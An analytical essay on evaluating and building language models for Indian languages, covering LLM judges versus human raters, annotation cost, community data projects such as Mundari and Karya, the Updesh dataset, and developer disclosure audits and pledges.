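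Some of the human results are also puzzling. In pairwise comparisons, raters called both answers bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time, yet the average standalone score was 2.57 out of 3. Raters may be more critical when they compare answers, or some may have misunderstood the options.

Two people rated many of the answers, but the researchers compared the two resulting leaderboards instead of reporting how often the raters agreed on individual answers. The top three models were the same on both leaderboards, with moderate disagreement in the middle. Leaderboards can be similar even when judges often disagree about individual answers, as the pilot's judges showed.

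The judges improved when the team put examples of human ratings in their instructions. Sarvam-M's tau with human raters rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth on the revised leaderboard. Qwen3, which already matched human raters better, gained less. This suggests that the problem arises partly because the judges misapplied the scoring criteria, which a few good examples can correct. None of the judges in these studies was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures may overstate the problem for a developer who uses one of those models.

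### What speakers notice

The best support for the fourth premise comes from the models' answers. A Bengali speaker asked why paying an electricity bill online saves money and whether it is safe. The model recommended bKash, Nagad and Rocket, which are payment services in Bangladesh, when an Indian user would need UPI or PhonePe. The mistake is understandable, since Bengali is spoken in both countries and the model did not have the user's location, but the answer is useless to a user in Kolkata. Raters also marked down a Gujarati answer that translated English phrases such as "stepping stone" word for word.

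Local knowledge was also where people saw the largest differences between models. The LLM judges gave it an average of 2.72 out of 3, the highest of their four marks, even though Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with only the question and answer can't meaningfully assess it. The study doesn't give the judges' scores for the answers that speakers criticised, so readers can't see how many of those failures the judges missed.

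Some failures have more to do with the user's needs than with local facts. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. The answer is legally correct, but it ignores her dilemma. CIP's preferred reply offers a confidential helpline and explains that a protection order is different from sending her husband to jail. The example is invented and only illustrates why a rater might reject an answer that contains no factual error.

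However, native speakers may lack the medical knowledge to judge whether an answer is accurate. Raters in the pilot found accuracy hard to judge, even when asked only whether an answer seemed correct. The full study replaced accuracy with trustworthiness, which is easier to rate but isn't the same, since people can trust a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

The team consulted eleven specialists from six organisations, who discussed a few answers, mostly in English, in workshops on health, education and finance. The health experts warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor urgently, because frightened patients may use them as a reason to delay. An organisation from Nagaland, in India's north-east, objected that models recommend technology courses when many young people there want to train in beauty and spa work. These observations are useful, but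 they don't show how often the thousands of health answers were medically wrong.

### Cost and scarce evaluators

At 10 rupees each, the 90,000 judgments in PARIKSHA cost about 900,000 rupees (roughly $11,000) before training and coordination, so wages were not the main obstacle. The judgments also took around 7,600 hours.

The larger problem is that the work grows quickly. Twenty Hindi models make 190 pairs, so 20 questions require 3,800 comparisons. The team also repeated a tenth of these with the answers swapped as a check. With 500 questions and three raters per comparison, Hindi alone would need 285,000 judgments. Developers would probably release new models before the raters finished.

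For many languages, the first difficulty is finding people who can judge a model's output. Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that developers can now build models for low-resource languages much faster than communities can evaluate them. Judging fluency, safety and cultural fit takes more than being able to read the language, and people with the necessary knowledge are scarce. He acknowledges that his evidence comes mostly from Africa. Samiksha covered widely spoken languages and had an established company to recruit its raters, but it still relied on unpaid interviews with civil-society organisations.

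The lab proposes dividing evaluation between LLM judges and people. Hamna and colleagues suggest that LLM judges rank large numbers of answers and pick out those that need attention, while people check the judges' calibration and decide the risky cases. Bhat and colleagues were more cautious after the full study, recommending people for assessing overall quality and LLM judges for finding specific kinds of error.

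The change makes sense after GPT-5's result, but the evidence for the new role is also weak. In PARIKSHA, the judge was worse than people at spotting grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. In the full Samiksha study, the judges disagreed most about content and language quality, the two marks that depend on finding errors. A judge that passes invented claims, as GPT-4 did with Llamavaad, would also fail to send those answers to a person. To find such errors, people would have to review a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

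The plan is also weakest for the languages with the worst shortage, because LLM judges, as Marivate points out, lack the same training data as the models they assess. He also discusses saving effort by having people rate only the questions that best distinguish good models from bad ones. But identifying those questions requires a good number of human ratings, which the least-resourced languages don't have.

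## Changing how models are built and reported

The languages that lack human ratings also lack training data, so better tests alone would not improve models for their speakers. The lab therefore wants developers to work with speakers of these languages when building models, and to report how well the models work in each language.

### Building with speakers

In her TED talk *The giant leaps in language technology — and who's left behind*, Bali points out that speech technology supports just over a hundred of the world's thousands of languages. The technology leaves out languages that are missing from its data. In a Microsoft Research podcast, she gives the example of Gondi, which has about three million speakers in India, more than Welsh has. Much of the official information about government schemes and forest laws reaches Gondi speakers only in Hindi.

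She also argues that speakers should choose what gets built. Researchers tend to think of translation and speech recognition. But after her team described what it could do, speakers of Idu Mishmi, a language of north-eastern India with fewer than 12,000 speakers, asked for a dictionary on their phones. Design choices also matter, because an app that verifies users by phone number shuts out women who have no phone or don't feel safe giving their number.

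In 2018, Microsoft Research India and IIT Kharagpur, an engineering university, began studying what the Munda community needed to keep its language, Mundari, alive. The community has about a million people in eastern India, but schools there teach larger languages and hardly any Mundari is online. The project started with a vocabulary game for schoolchildren. Community members then translated sentences from Hindi, and the lab built a tool that suggests the next Mundari word as the translator types. Two speakers recorded the translated sentences in Karya's phone app, providing paired text and speech to train a system that reads Mundari aloud.

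Microsoft's account of the project gives no accuracy figures for the resulting systems, so it is better evidence that a community can create data than that the data led to useful tools. The project also doesn't fully follow Bali's principles. It moved from a children's game to translation, speech recognition and synthetic speech, which are much the same applications she says researchers think of first, and the account doesn't say whether the Mundas asked for the change. Because the sentences were originally in Hindi, they may also reflect little of Munda life. A translation system needs paired sentences, but a synthetic voice could be trained just as well on stories first told in Mundari.

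Karya began as a project at the lab under the researcher Vivek Seshadri and later became independent. Bali says it pays a little over the minimum wage and gives workers a royalty each time it sells the data they created. That is a better deal than a single payment, but the royalty adds income only if Karya resells the data, which is probably easier for Hindi than for Mundari.

Bali expects demand to grow. Colleagues once advised her to work on German instead of Hindi, which few people then thought was commercially viable. She now makes the same economic case for other languages with millions of speakers, though it is harder to make for smaller languages such as Idu Mishmi.

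### Updesh

If a language already has some text online, a model can generate more training data from it. In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 9.5 million examples of requests and answers in 13 Indian languages and English. Developers use such examples for fine-tuning, which is further training that helps an existing model follow instructions better.

Despite the project's emphasis on local sources, about 7.3 million of the examples are reasoning and mathematics problems from English datasets, which Meta's Llama 3.1 translated. The team's reasoning is that logic and arithmetic depend little on culture. The other 2.15 million examples come mostly from local-language text:

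1. The team collected Wikipedia pages in each language. For cultural questions, it searched two or three levels down from Wikipedia's categories on Indian culture and sampled 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, food and architecture.
2. Qwen3-235B read a page and wrote a task in the same language, such as a question that requires facts from several parts of the text.
3. In a second pass, the model wrote the answer. For stories it worked in reverse, writing the story first and then a request that could have produced it.
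4. Automatic filters removed text that was repetitive or in the wrong language.

The filters dropped less than 2% of most kinds of example, but 17% of the translations from English. Assamese lost the most, because Qwen often wrote Bengali instead. The two languages share a script, and Bengali has far more text.

Native speakers then checked 2,000 items in five of the languages and gave the lowest of three marks in only 27 of about 10,000 ratings. These ratings suggest that the text is fluent and usable, but they don't settle the objection that generated data carries the biases of its source and of the model that wrote it. Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban customs over rural and minority ones. Raters see one answer at a time, so they can't notice which festivals Wikipedia leaves out.

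The team fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4. The table shows some of Phi-4's results. The understanding score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The generation score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely translations and summaries match reference texts.

| Language | Understanding, before | Understanding, after | Generation, before | Generation, after |
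|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 42.2 | 70.3 | 25.4 | 32.6 |
| Urdu | 62.2 | 75.6 | 32.1 | 34.7 |
| Nepali | 48.1 | 58.2 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Tamil | 48.0 | 51.5 | 30.7 | 40.0 |
| Hindi | 60.4 | 61.8 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Punjabi | 54.2 | 57.6 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| Average of all languages | 53.4 | 59.7 | 34.6 | 36.9 |

Understanding improved most in Assamese and generation in Tamil, while generation got worse in Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali and, very slightly, Gujarati. The Assamese gain appears to come from a single test, the translated reading exam Belebele, on which Phi-4 gained about 20 points across all languages. Updesh includes some 700,000 reading exercises, so part of the gain probably comes from training on that kind of question.

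Llama's average generation score rose much more, from 8.9 to 36.4, well above its scores with three rival datasets. But one of those datasets, Bactrian-X, which consists of translated English instructions, gave Llama a higher understanding score (45.4 against 42.9).

The best evidence for local sources seems to come from training on each part of Updesh separately. Phi-4 did almost as well when trained on the Wikipedia-based part alone as on the whole dataset, but its generation score dropped sharply, to 1.8, when it was trained on the translated part alone. Chitale and colleagues conclude that their method beats simple translation. However, the Wikipedia-based part also contains translation and summarisation exercises, which are the tasks the generation tests measure, and the translated part contains neither. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of task in both parts.

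The team also ran a test closer to everyday use. Following Samiksha's method, it collected 4,399 questions in 11 languages on the same four fields and had seven fine-tuned versions of Phi-4 answer them. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs, making all 91,982 comparisons without human raters, although the lab's studies had found LLM judges unreliable in Indian languages.

A model trained on Updesh with a shorter text limit came first, with an Elo rating of 1696. The model trained on IndicAlign, an older dataset that mixes translation, crowdsourcing and conversations generated from Wikipedia, came second with 1659, which gives it about a 45% chance of beating the winner. The model trained on Updesh with the standard limit came third with 1607, so the text limit made more difference than the choice between the two leading datasets. The original Phi-4 was not among the seven models compared,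 so the test can't show whether training on Updesh improved its answers to these questions.

### What developers report

The lab's other demand is disclosure. As part of their October 2026 audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and eight were closed. Each release could earn one point for each of five disclosures: the languages in its training data, any multilingual benchmark, the languages tested, a method for detecting contamination, and the results of that check.

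The average score was 1.87 out of 5. Open models averaged 2.47 and closed models 0.75. Eight releases (35%) reported no multilingual benchmark, and 20 (87%) gave no contamination analysis. No closed model disclosed the mix of languages in its training data. Only four releases reported multilingual safety tests: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A.

Even developers who report results seldom use the same tests. The three most popular multilingual datasets each appeared in only four releases, and tests written in local languages, such as MILU, rarely appeared. Sarvam trained its model on 22 Indian languages but seems to have relied mainly on its own new test, scored by an LLM judge.

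These figures measure only what developers publish, and some developers may run tests they keep private. The newest models named are also several versions old. But a buyer choosing a model for a clinic in Odisha can use only published results.

The paper proposes a standard "multilingual evaluation card" that would require developers to list their datasets for each language and account for contamination. The proposal is one sentence long and doesn't include a template. Elsewhere the paper says that reports should explain what was tested, how the data was created, which contexts it covers and what conclusions the results can support. Such a card would have required Anthropic to break down Claude Fable 5.1's average on MILU by language. It would take little extra work for developers who already run the tests, but the paper doesn't say who would enforce it.

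The appendix introduces a breakdown by model but gives only group averages and selected examples, none of them from Microsoft, so it is unclear whether the audit covered any of the company's models. Microsoft's Phi-4 does appear in the separate contamination tests, which do not measure what a company discloses. STAMP flagged 3.0% of Phi-4's dataset–language pairs, the second-lowest share of the seven models.

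Benchmark creators are not much more open. Of the 51 benchmarks in the audit, the creators described who their annotators were for 8 and reported what they paid them for 17.

### The New Delhi commitments and IndQA

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

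The companies pledged to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. Their second pledge, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", was to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, *Fortune*).

Both pledges are voluntary. The usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but the published summaries give no deadline, list of languages or minimum standard for the testing pledge. Companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme.

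Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the pledge a "massive step forward" but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want evaluators independent of AI companies and regular publication of detailed results. They credit the pledge to years of work by researchers and advocates in general. They cite the lab's survey of benchmarks and praise Samiksha, but don't say that either led to the pledge.

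There is little sign yet of what the commitments have changed. The lab's October audit mentions them but doesn't compare signatories' releases before and after February. Anthropic publishes scores by language, but it was already doing so in 2025. It also announced evaluations with Karya and two other Indian organisations during the summit.

That week, Smith and Crampton said in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade, including spending on data centres and training programmes. The language projects are much smaller. Microsoft and partners including the Gates Foundation are together putting $5.5 million into LINGUA Africa, a fund for African language data and models. Microsoft is also helping to extend AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with 7,000 pilot prompts for Hindi, Tamil,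 Malay, Japanese and Korean that are based on local risks instead of translations. It also promised further work on Samiksha.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), published before the summit, presents 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life, created with help from 261 experts. The questions cover 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, experts listed criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each criterion a weight. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

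This is close to what the lab recommends, except that a model still does the grading. Checking an answer against an expert's list is easier than judging its overall quality, so the grader may be more reliable than the judges in Samiksha. However, OpenAI gives no figure for the grader's agreement with people. The company also kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, which leaves room to measure progress but may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against others. As with TyDiQA, the questions differ between languages, so scores can't be compared across languages.

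### Scale and commercial interest

This special effort may not be necessary, because general models have improved quickly in languages other than English. OpenAI reports significant progress on IndQA over successive models. On MILU, fine-tuning on Updesh raised Phi-4's score from 49.2% to 51.2%, while the scores of leading commercial models rose from about 75% in 2024 to 93% in 2026. Phi-4 is far smaller and the testing methods differ, but for anyone who can use the best commercial models, waiting for the next one has so far brought much larger gains.

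Scale alone may not have produced them. Developers may also have added a great deal of Indian-language data, and since no closed model in the audit disclosed its training languages, outsiders can't separate the effect of scale from that of data. Bali welcomes large models because they can adapt to a new language with less data, but they still need some, and Mundari has very little. Transfer from related languages can help, but the Updesh results suggest that it is unreliable. Across 16 languages missing from its training data, Phi-4's generation score rose by less than a point on average, and it fell in Bhojpuri and Maithili.

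Microsoft also has an interest in the outcome. Smith and Crampton describe language as a major barrier to the spread of AI, and the company would gain customers if that barrier fell. Some of the lab's findings are awkward for Microsoft, however. Samiksha's raters gave the lowest standalone scores to GPT-5, which is made by OpenAI, a company in which Microsoft has invested heavily. The lab has promised to release the data and code behind Updesh and the audit, which would let outsiders check them.

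Those releases would not make the lab independent in the sense Bhatia and colleagues want, especially since Karya, which supplied raters for the lab's main studies, began at the lab. A simple first step would be to publish how Microsoft's own models score on the audit's five questions.
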